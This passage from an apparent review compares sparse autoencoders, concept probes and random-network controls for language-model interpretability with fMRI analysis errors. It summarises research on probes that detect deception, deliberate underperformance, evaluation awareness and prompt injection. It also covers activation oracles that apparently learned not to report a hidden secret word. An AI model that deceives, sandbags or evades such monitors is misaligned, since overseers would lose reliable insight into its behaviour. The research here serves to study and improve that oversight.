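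Lubana and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the activations near some point vary in more dimensions than the number of features an SAE can use, the SAE can keep its error low only by switching which features it uses within that small area. They suggest that this contributes to feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. A researcher might then mistake a continuous quantity for a set of separate concepts.

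It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The proof depends on how activations vary within a small area, whereas the measurements compared activations from different texts. SAEs also usually allow more than one or two features per token, and those in Luo and colleagues' study used about 20.

SAE features can also be unstable over time. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the correlation between features in consecutive video frames fell from 0.435 to 0.277 after SAE encoding. A feature for a hand pushing an object might disappear for a frame or two and then return.

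### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues proposed an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into two parts:

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ).

The predictable code pₜ comes from an attention step that combines the codes of earlier tokens. The novel code nₜ is a sparse code for whatever remains. The method applies the sparsity and independence assumptions only to the novel code, although the researchers acknowledge that this code may not be independent over time either.

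On stories, web text and computer code, the method explained 73 to 79 percent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, compared with 72 to 79 percent for the best standard SAE. The two methods produced quite different codes despite the similar fit.

| Test | Predictable code | Standard SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to slow changes in the activations | 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.37 |
| Similarity to fast changes | 0.18 | 0.54 |
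| Stories with clear events | Groups tokens by event | Mostly group tokens by word |
| "The old man the boat" | Reflects the correct reading, with "man" as a verb | Reflect the misleading reading |
| Conversations | Separates user from assistant | Separate them poorly |

Some of these differences follow from the design. The predictable code averages over earlier tokens, so it should change slowly. Tokens within one event are also closer together than tokens from different events, so even a simple moving average would tend to group them by event. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* found that smoothing ordinary SAE features after training also made them steadier, but that training for steadiness produced features that were more informative too.

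An intervention provided stronger evidence. The researchers placed words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk between neighboring words. The model learned from this text which words could come next, and the predictable code recovered the shape of the grid. The researchers then used each type of code to change the last activation so that it represented a different position on the grid. With the predictable code, the model's next-word predictions changed as expected for four of the nine positions, which none of the other codes achieved.

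The method worked less well in a deeper layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the predictable code no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard SAEs' assumptions may suit deeper layers better. If so, researchers need to choose assumptions for each layer, just as fMRI analysts may need a different response curve for each brain region.

### Learning how long each feature lasts

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level information, such as meaning and intent, stays nearly constant throughout a sequence, and trains a preselected group of features to reflect this. The assumption is reasonable for a short passage on one topic but not for a text that changes topic.

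Luo and colleagues instead let training determine how long each feature lasts. Their persistent SAE gives feature j a state

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t),

where aⱼ(t) is the feature's new activation at token t and λⱼ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Written out over earlier tokens, the state is

(1 − λⱼ)[aⱼ(t) + λⱼaⱼ(t − 1) + λⱼ²aⱼ(t − 2) + …].

This is the linear convolution model with an exponential response curve. It is the closest counterpart to an HRF in this research, although the researchers assume only the curve's shape and learn a separate duration for each feature.

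Persistent SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as standard ones. Most features were fast and responded to specific words or phrases, while the slowest 1 percent tended to follow broad topics. A probe using the slowest features could identify a text's subject almost as well as one using features chosen with subject labels.

The researchers also tested whether slow features could help detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page, email or other text. They used records of failed attacks so that a monitor could not just look for the harmful action. They ran Gemma-2-2B on these records and trained probes on its activations at the end of the untrusted text. The accuracy of probes on standard SAE features fell toward chance at tokens further from that text, while probes on slow features retained a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later. Steering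 along the slow features also changed Gemma's answer about whether an injection had occurred.

The learned curves probably do not explain how the signal lasted so long. The highest λ among Luo and colleagues' example slow features is 0.918. At that rate, only about 1 percent of a feature's state would remain after 50 tokens. Unless the monitoring relied on much slower features, the later signal must have come mainly from features switching on again, a possibility the researchers also raise. Attention can retrieve information from far back in the text, so we cannot infer from a feature's decay rate how long the model can use that information.

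The text itself can keep a feature active too. Luo and colleagues compared ordinary documents with sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. The signal along a feature's direction decayed with distance as a power law, with an exponent of −0.32 in ordinary documents and about −0.9 in the mixed sequences. At 100 tokens, the signal would therefore be about 23 percent of its value at 1 token in ordinary documents and less than 2 percent in mixed sequences. Much of the persistence depends on the document staying on the same topic.

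### How an SAE's design affects what it finds

The problem includes assumptions about concepts as well as time. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each common type of SAE assumes a particular arrangement of concepts.

| Type | How it limits active features | Concepts it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Penalizes the total size of the weights | Those on one side of a flat boundary |
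| JumpReLU | Uses a threshold for each feature and penalizes the number active | Those on one side of a flat boundary |
| TopK | Keeps only the K largest weights | Those that point in different directions and have the same number of dimensions |

Suppose a model represents small, medium and large as 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction. A ReLU feature can respond to "large" alone or to "medium" and "large" together, but not to "medium" alone. A TopK SAE has trouble too, because all three activations point the same way. In experiments ranging from artificial data to real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that violated their assumptions. A new SAE designed for such concepts recovered some of them.

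*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a more basic choice between representing concepts as directions and representing them as points. Standard SAEs use directions, while other methods use points and rebuild each activation as a mixture of nearby ones. For the days-of-the-week circle, a standard SAE would try to find a few directions that span the circle, and the other methods would try to find points along it.

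The number of features an SAE can use for each token also affects what those features represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an SAE mixes correlated features to reduce its reconstruction error if this number is too low, and can also learn mixed features if it is too high. They concluded that most commonly used SAEs allow too few.

For example, suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions, and a dataset contains equal numbers of activations with A alone, B alone and both, along with many that contain neither. Suppose also that an SAE has two features but can use only one per activation. If its features are A and B, it leaves 25 percent of the squared signal unexplained, because it can represent only one concept when both are present. If the mixture 0.85A + 0.53B replaces A, only about 10 percent is unexplained, so the SAE fits the data better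 with a wrong feature. If it could use both features at once, the true directions would reconstruct every activation exactly.

A wrong HRF causes the same kind of error, as in the example of the cue and the picture. In both cases, an incorrect assumption changes which explanation fits best, so a good fit cannot confirm that the explanation is right. The SAE can make this error even with perfect recordings, because its incorrect assumption is about how concepts combine within an activation.

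### Whether an SAE can be useful without being correct

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They cite evidence that separately trained SAEs can learn different individual features even though groups of those features span similar subspaces. A claim about a subspace may therefore be more reliable than a claim about one feature within it.

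One possible defense of SAEs is that they can be useful without finding the model's true components. Features that help detect prompt injections in new records have practical value whether or not the model uses them as separate units. The persistent SAE's results support this defense, at least for that task. Similarly, an fMRI analysis with an imperfect response curve can still distinguish two conditions.

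The defense is weaker when researchers use SAEs to explain how a model works or to show that it lacks some concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that an SAE can contain information about a concept even if no single feature is active for every example of it. If researchers find no feature for deception, for instance, the model might still represent deception across several features or in a form the SAE cannot separate.

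## Concept probes that respond to correlated attributes

Researchers can look for a concept in a model by training a probe on labeled examples instead of searching through SAE features. But concepts rarely vary independently. Restaurant reviews that praise the service often praise the food too, so a probe for opinions of the service may also respond to opinions of the food. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls such an attribute a nuisance, meaning one that is distinct from the target concept but may be correlated with it.

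### How a perfect ranking can hide a mixed score

Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it criticizes it, and define N the same way for the food. Suppose a probe's score is T + 0.5N.

| Review | T | N | Score |
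|---|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every review with good service scores above every review with bad service, so the AUROC is 1, the same as for a probe that responds to T alone. But changing only the opinion of the food moves the score by 0.5. In the fMRI example of the cue and the picture, the fit was similarly perfect even though the model attributed the response to the wrong event. The error here is milder, since the probe does respond to the service.

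If the scores are noisy, the mixed probe can look better. Suppose we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both scores, and the opinions of food and service agree in 90 percent of reviews. The mixed probe then has an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for the probe that responds to T alone. If the two opinions are unrelated, the mixed probe drops to 0.90 and the T-only probe stays at 0.92. A researcher who compares the probes on new reviews with the original correlation will therefore pick the wrong one.

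### Editing one attribute at a time

Klein tested probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The target and nuisance attributes agreed in 90 percent of the training texts. Each probe took as input the average activation over a text at one of seven layers. Some probes used the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Others used logistic regression or partial least squares, which predicts the label from a few directions related to it.

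Klein measured a probe's sensitivity to the nuisance attribute by editing texts to change only that attribute. The sensitivity is the average change in the score divided by the average difference in score between the two target classes. It is 0.5 for the score T + 0.5N.

People had already written edited versions of the restaurant reviews. For the other texts, a language model made the edits, such as swapping the pronouns in a biography or replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models then judged each pair of texts without labels showing which was the original or which attribute was supposed to change. Klein kept only the edits that both judges accepted, between 41 and 93 percent depending on the setting. One of the judges was the model that had made the edits, which weakens this check. However, when Klein reversed the opinion in some accepted Amazon edits, at most 8 percent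 of the reversed versions passed both judges. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06.

The table shows the range of sensitivities among probes whose AUROCs were statistically equivalent to the best one's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
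| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For some of the restaurant probes, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. AUROC was a poor predictor of this problem. Among the more accurate probes, a higher AUROC was associated with lower sensitivity to the correlated attribute in some settings and higher sensitivity in others.

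Klein also trained toxicity probes on online comments in which toxicity usually coincided with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate probes usually gave higher toxicity scores to harmless comments about these groups than to toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

### Reducing the influence of a nuisance

The probes learned these associations from their training data, including ones that don't exist in ordinary text. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative Amazon reviews, whereas negation is about twice as common in negative ones. Yet when Klein made both equally correlated with negative opinions in the training data, the probes' median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 to first-person wording and 0.05 to 0.06 to negation.

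Training on data without the correlation largely solved the problem. The average effect of the edits fell to within 0.08 of zero for the best probes in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where it was still 0.02 to 0.28 for Qwen. The edits often had larger effects on individual restaurant reviews, but in opposite directions that partly canceled out in the average.

One reason may be that the models represent opinions of food and service along similar directions, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. Suppose the cosine is 0.7 and changing either opinion moves the activation equally far. A service probe based on the difference between class averages will then respond to food 0.7 times as strongly as to service, even if its training data are balanced. Logistic regression can reduce this error by choosing a direction closer to perpendicular to the food direction.

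Researchers can't always balance their training data, so Klein also tested two remedies for probes trained on correlated data. One is to choose the probe that does best on examples where the target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews with good service and bad food. The other is erasure, which estimates the directions in which activations change with the nuisance when the target stays the same, removes them, and trains a probe on what remains. Both remedies require nuisance labels but not edited texts.

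| Sensitivity in Qwen | Best overall AUROC | Best on disagreeing examples | Best on disagreeing examples, with erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Amazon, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

These gains cost little accuracy. The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012 without erasure and 0.007 with it.

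Klein's results apply only to the nuisance attributes tested, so the probes may also respond to attributes that nobody labeled. The experiments used linear probes on two fairly small models. The 90 percent correlation is realistic for the biographies, where 85 percent of surgeons are men and 91 percent of nurses are women, but it is artificial for first-person wording.

Some attributes are so closely related that they are hard to balance. Many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammatical category may only detect word identity. Shen and colleagues' encoding probe can test whether grammatical category still helps predict the activations once word identity is included.

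### Deception probes on new data

New datasets can expose nuisances that researchers haven't thought of, because accidental correlations in one dataset often don't hold in another. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B had an opportunity to lie. They tested it on three other datasets and compared it with probes trained on those datasets.

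| Test dataset | Trained on role-playing | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting whether it used insider information | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Answering a follow-up question after hiding this | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberately underperforming on some tasks | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The scores are AUROCs, and each probe in the last column was tested on held-out examples. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect deception in all three datasets, but the role-playing probe relied on directions that worked less well outside its own dataset.

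Yoo and Skapars searched the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations for better directions. They had a language model read the examples at both ends of each component and rate how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. A component that separated denials from detailed answers got a high rating, while one that depended heavily on an explicit "No" got a low one.

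A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, up from 0.706. On deliberate underperformance, the score rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. A search that used labels from the new datasets found components that scored 0.929 and 0.832 respectively, so better directions existed. The first method needs no data from the new setting, but the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset.

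A probe's performance can also depend on the instructions used to train it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to distinguish activations that follow honest instructions from those that follow deceptive ones. The same factual statements came after both kinds of instruction. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5 percent for the choice of statements.

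A probe trained using generic instructions to be honest or deceptive had AUROCs between 0.374 and 0.984 on ten other datasets. In one failure, the probe flagged a model's truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson and had instructions to protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify true statements as deceptive when a role calls for a lie.

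### Truth or obedience

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes confuse truth with other attributes by making the two conflict. In one test, a model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the eight probes from earlier work had AUROCs below 0.4, so they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The eighth did well on this test but got every comparison backward on another.

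The researchers also had models answer factual questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as a normal assistant, even if it fit the character. Most of the earlier probes could distinguish the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones. But a probe could do this just by detecting the instructions to play a character, which came before only the false answers. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character instructions, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328.

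Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe partly on examples in which the instructions required a false answer. It scored 0.976 on the character test and perfectly on all three tests of conflicting attributes. They designed its training to pass those three tests, so the character result is better evidence that it generalizes. A probe can also pass the three tests and still fail the character test. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored nearly perfectly on all three but only 0.171 on the character test, so it must have been responding to something else.

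*Rift* (2026) has more encouraging results for deception probes in general. It reports that a linear probe trained on one model family could detect deception in others, and that probes also transferred across languages and ways of eliciting lies. In the language test, padding the honest prompts to the length of the longer lie prompts did not remove the effect, so prompt length does not explain it. However, the two sets of prompts may differ in other ways that also carry over between languages.

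### When the wording of a prompt determines the result

Probes for evaluation awareness are meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers often build them by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the tasks the same, wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, and built a probe from each of the 36 pairs.

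Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. A researcher could therefore have concluded either that awareness rises with size or that it falls. Four models are few for a correlation, but Noël also found both positive and negative trends in two other model families.

Using more tasks would not fix this. Probes built with the same wording but different tasks had nearly identical directions, with a cosine of 0.9995, while those built with different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. Noël estimates that reliable comparisons between models need at least nine or ten wordings, and possibly many more.

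In the test data, the examples labeled as tests were multiple-choice questions and those labeled as ordinary use were real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words could distinguish them with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël scrambled the labels used to build a published set of probes, the resulting directions still scored 70 to 116 percent as far from chance as the published ones. These probes may still detect some awareness of being tested, but their scores are weak evidence of it.

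### Language proficiency across corpora

Testing probes on held-out examples from their training datasets can hide such problems, much as shuffled splits did in the brain studies. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) used linear and nonlinear probes on seven language models to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. The essays came from nine collections in seven languages. For comparison, a simple model was trained using only the lengths of essays, sentences and words.

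The scores below measure agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Predictor | New essays from the same collections | Essays from a collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, on average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text lengths | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes lost most of their advantage over the simple model on unfamiliar collections. They may have learned to recognize the collections rather than the writer's proficiency. About 96 percent of the Italian essays were at the lower levels A2 or B1, while 76 percent of the essays in one English collection were at B2 or above, so a probe could make a good guess from the language or topic alone.

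Nonlinear probes did not solve the problem. But the test was hard, because the collections used different rating methods and leaving one out often removed an entire language from training. The models may still have a general representation of proficiency that these probes missed.

### Why sparse probes select different neurons

Correlations can also mislead researchers who use probes to locate a concept in particular neurons. A sparse probe is trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which makes it use only a few neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and a probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. It could put all the weight on either neuron or divide it equally. The penalty is 1 in every case, so it doesn't favor any of these options. If the neurons are nearly identical, a little noise can determine which one the probe selects. A penalty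 on squared weights would favor dividing the weight equally, since 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5 rather than 1. Closely overlapping events in fMRI pose a similar problem.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) examined a method that uses sparse probes to identify "hallucination neurons". The probes predicted whether a model would answer questions correctly. For Gemma 3 4B, the probes selected between 4 and 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons on each of three datasets. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron.

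The selections were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the process on resampled data, two selections shared on average 45 to 69 percent of their combined neurons. With a penalty on squared weights, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons remained among the highest ranked.

The probes were still useful for detecting hallucinations. One trained on general web questions had an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, even though separate probes for the two datasets had no neurons in common. Switching off nine selected neurons reduced the model's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, but switching off random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2 percent, so the additional effect was small. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry information about hallucinations, but not that they are the only place the model represents it.

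### Using a probe as a detector or as a measurement

A probe can be a useful detector even if it doesn't measure the concept in its name. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of their ten deception datasets and tested them on the rest. On nine datasets, the AUROC was at least 0.993. These probes might partly respond to something that accompanies deception, but that doesn't matter if it also accompanies deception wherever people use the probes.

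Developers therefore need to test a detector on data that closely match its intended use. Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which kind of deception matters, training a probe for it, and checking the probe on similar scenarios. They also suggest combining several specialized probes. Developers should repeat these tests when the model, its instructions or its users change, because the correlations the probe relies on may change too.

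Developers also need to check the threshold for raising an alarm, which AUROC ignores. The probe that scored 0.809 on biomedical questions ranked the answers fairly well, but at its original threshold its balanced accuracy was only 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The threshold matters even more when the event is rare. If 1 in 1,000 answers is deceptive, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, only about 8 percent of its alarms will be correct. Developers should also check which examples a detector gets wrong, since a toxicity detector with a good average score can still flag harmless comments about particular groups.

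Using a probe's score as a measurement, for example to claim that one model is more aware of tests than another, requires more evidence. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) offers a checklist for embedding-based measures that also suits probes. The score should be stable under small, reasonable changes to the method and agree with an independent measure of the same concept. It should also be distinct from nuisance attributes and add information beyond them. Klein recommends naming the plausible nuisances and, where possible, editing texts to change only one at a time. Passing these tests is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the score measures the concept, because there may be nuisances nobody has considered.

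Claiming that particular neurons encode a concept also requires evidence that the selection is stable and that correlated neurons would not do equally well. Even a valid measurement would not show that the model uses the concept to choose its next word. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed features that contributed to a probe's toxicity score in Gemma-2-2B. The score fell greatly, but the model's next word stayed the same.

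## What exact recording, untrained networks and interventions add

Palit and colleagues relied on being able to change the model's activations and run it again. fMRI researchers can't do this with a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) begin *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* by imagining that researchers could record and change every detail of neural activity. They point out that researchers already have this access to artificial networks, limited mainly by computing power. Outside the companies that build the models, researchers have it only for models with published weights. But Geiger, Harding and Icard cite decades of argument that such access to the brain would still leave us far from understanding thought.

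### What full access solves

| Advantage over fMRI | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Exact activations | Crediting a response to the wrong event because of a wrong HRF | Confusing a concept with a correlated attribute |
| Rerunning the same input | Mistaking scanner noise for a pattern | Drawing conclusions from too few texts or wordings |
| Comparison networks | Mistaking structure in the input or the method for something learned | Misnaming what the network learned |
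| Changing any activation | Mistaking correlation for cause | Misjudging a component's normal role |

Activations are recorded exactly, so there is no blood response to undo and no scanner noise for least squares to turn into false similarity. But an activation still contains information from earlier tokens, and attributes that are correlated in the text are usually correlated in the activations too.

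A person who sees a picture twice may remember it, but a model started afresh on the same text computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Researchers can therefore change one word and attribute every other difference in the activations to that change, which is why Klein's edited reviews were so informative. But running the same texts a hundred times provides no evidence about other texts. Noël's prompts led to contradictory trends even though every activation was recorded exactly.

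Exact activations also don't guarantee that the tool for reading them is reliable. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B identified the secret word 94 percent of the time. Accuracy was 71 percent for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word, and only 35 percent for those trained on a copy with the same secret word. Probes could still find the word inside these oracles, so the oracles had apparently learned not to report it.

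### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated false positives in fMRI by scanning a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found 16 active voxels out of 8,064, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

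The researchers tested each voxel separately at a threshold of 0.001. With 8,064 tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance, and these tend to form clusters because the analysis smooths the image. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

The analysis used the canonical HRF, but no other curve would have been more accurate, since a dead fish has no blood response. The choice of HRF therefore did not cause the false positives. In a later journal article, Bennett and colleagues describe drift and autocorrelation as separate problems that need their own corrections. They also report that 74 percent of the relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons.

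### Probing a random network

Méloux and colleagues ran a similar demonstration on BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They replaced all its weights with random numbers, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 uncorrected for multiple comparisons. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

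The two results have different causes. The researchers expect a correction for multiple comparisons to remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's success isn't due to chance, because a random network still receives real sentences, whereas the salmon's brain received nothing from the photographs. Suppose each word has a random but fixed vector, and we average the vectors in a sentence. A linear probe on that average in effect gives each word a score and averages the scores. It can therefore learn a high score for "excellent" and a low one for "awful", even though the network has learned nothing. Random layers distort this information without destroying it.

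A probe on a trained network should therefore have to beat the same probe on random networks. Méloux and colleagues propose repeating the whole analysis on B randomized networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 randomized networks and about 0.01 with 100. The researchers applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 randomized networks for each.

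| Property | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | Every layer much better than guessing | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Accuracy highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | Even the first vectors much better than guessing | Final layers significantly better |

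BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, and the probes used only 1,000 sentences, so a larger study might detect a difference. But the usual comparison with guessing would have seemed to give strong evidence of learning in every layer.

For the location task, the researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained word vectors. These vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the places' coordinates, and the last random layer explained about 38 percent. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, but the researchers describe the improvement as slight, so the random networks' scores must have differed very little from one another. Random layers also lose some of the information in the word vectors, so a trained layer could beat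 them just by preserving it. A layer's score should also exceed that of the word vectors before we conclude that the layer has added something.

### What a random network controls for

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one with random weights controls for information already in the input, the probe's flexibility and any advantage from the architecture. The brain studies needed this comparison because untrained models predicted scans using sentence length and position.

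Comparing a trained network with a random one can show that training made a difference, but not which property the trained network has learned. If a probe for opinions of a restaurant's service responds to opinions of its food, it may still score far higher on the trained network, because that network represents both kinds of opinion more clearly. The higher score would not show that the probe measures opinions of the service, or that the model uses those opinions.

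Researchers also have to choose what to randomize. Méloux and colleagues suggest options including resetting a single block, using a partly trained network, and applying a random rotation to the activations. A rotation mixes the neurons but preserves all distances and angles, so it is a good way to test whether individual neurons are special. It is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights the same way gives exactly the same predictions.

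An older method, the control task, randomizes the labels instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed it in 2019. Each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing words. If a probe scores 95 percent on parts of speech and 90 percent on arbitrary labels, it may have memorized the parts of speech too. Scores of 94 and 60 percent are better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Control tasks and random networks detect different errors, since a probe that can't memorize arbitrary labels may still find information that was already in the word vectors.

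### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs can also produce convincing results from random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. To score a feature, they gave a language model examples of text that activated the feature and had the language model write an explanation. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

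The average scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially for larger models. The SAEs also often reconstructed the activations of both about equally well. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's vector with new random numbers every time the word occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the random networks' features must depend on words having consistent vectors.

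One possible explanation is that random layers preserve sparse structure in the text. Most words are rare, so we can describe a text's word vectors as x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the sparse code z the same. An SAE trained on Wx could recover the same features as one trained on x. The nonlinear steps in a real network complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with such steps may even make their inputs look sparser.

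The SAEs did differ in what their features responded to. In random networks, a typical feature responded to one or a few words at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs fail on trained models. Someone who finds a convincing feature for "legal language" should check whether an SAE on a random network finds an equally convincing one that just responds to words like "plaintiff".

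### Four kinds of failure

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways an explanation of a network can fail. They don't apply the list to the blood response, but each kind of failure also occurs in fMRI.

| Failure | Meaning | Example from fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the sample or the number of tests | Active voxels in a dead salmon |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation the method allows fits poorly | A response curve that starts two seconds too early |
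| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Steady and flickering activity that produce the same signal |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The analysis measures something other than what the researcher reports | Longer activity that researchers report as a response to conflict |

The correlations in the random BERT demonstration contain estimation error, which larger samples and statistical corrections reduce. If a researcher also takes the probe's success to mean that BERT computes sentiment, the claim doesn't match what the probe measured. Testing random networks exposes much of this mismatch.

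The definition of misspecification doesn't cover the whole problem fMRI researchers face. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how poorly the best available explanation fits, but in the cue-and-picture example, the wrong response curve fit perfectly until the interval between the cue and the picture varied. A good fit is therefore reassuring only if the data include conditions under which a wrong explanation would fit poorly.

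Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the most serious problem, because more data of the same kind cannot solve it. They illustrate it with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1.

| Change to the network | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
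| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off either component has no effect. A researcher looking for the smallest part of the network that can do the task could therefore report A alone or B alone. The first four rows don't favor either explanation, and both are equally simple. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which an explanation with only B can't account for. The same test on B rules out the explanation with only A, so the correct explanation includes both.

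This example is easy because we know which test to run. In a large network, backup components may matter only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

### Removing, patching and steering

Most interventions on language models change an activation h along some direction v, which might come from a probe or an SAE. If v has length 1, the dot product h·v is how far h extends in that direction.

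| Intervention | New activation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, or ablation | h − (h·v)v | Test whether the model needs the information |
| Patching | h + ((h′ − h)·v)v | Insert the value from another input, whose activation is h′ |
| Steering | h + αv | Push the model toward a concept by an amount α |

Suppose v represents whether the subject is singular or plural in "The keys to the cabinet". Removing v should bring the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" closer together. Patching v from "The key to the cabinet" should make the model continue with "is", and steering with v should make one verb more likely whatever the subject. Researchers can also remove or patch a whole component, such as an attention head.

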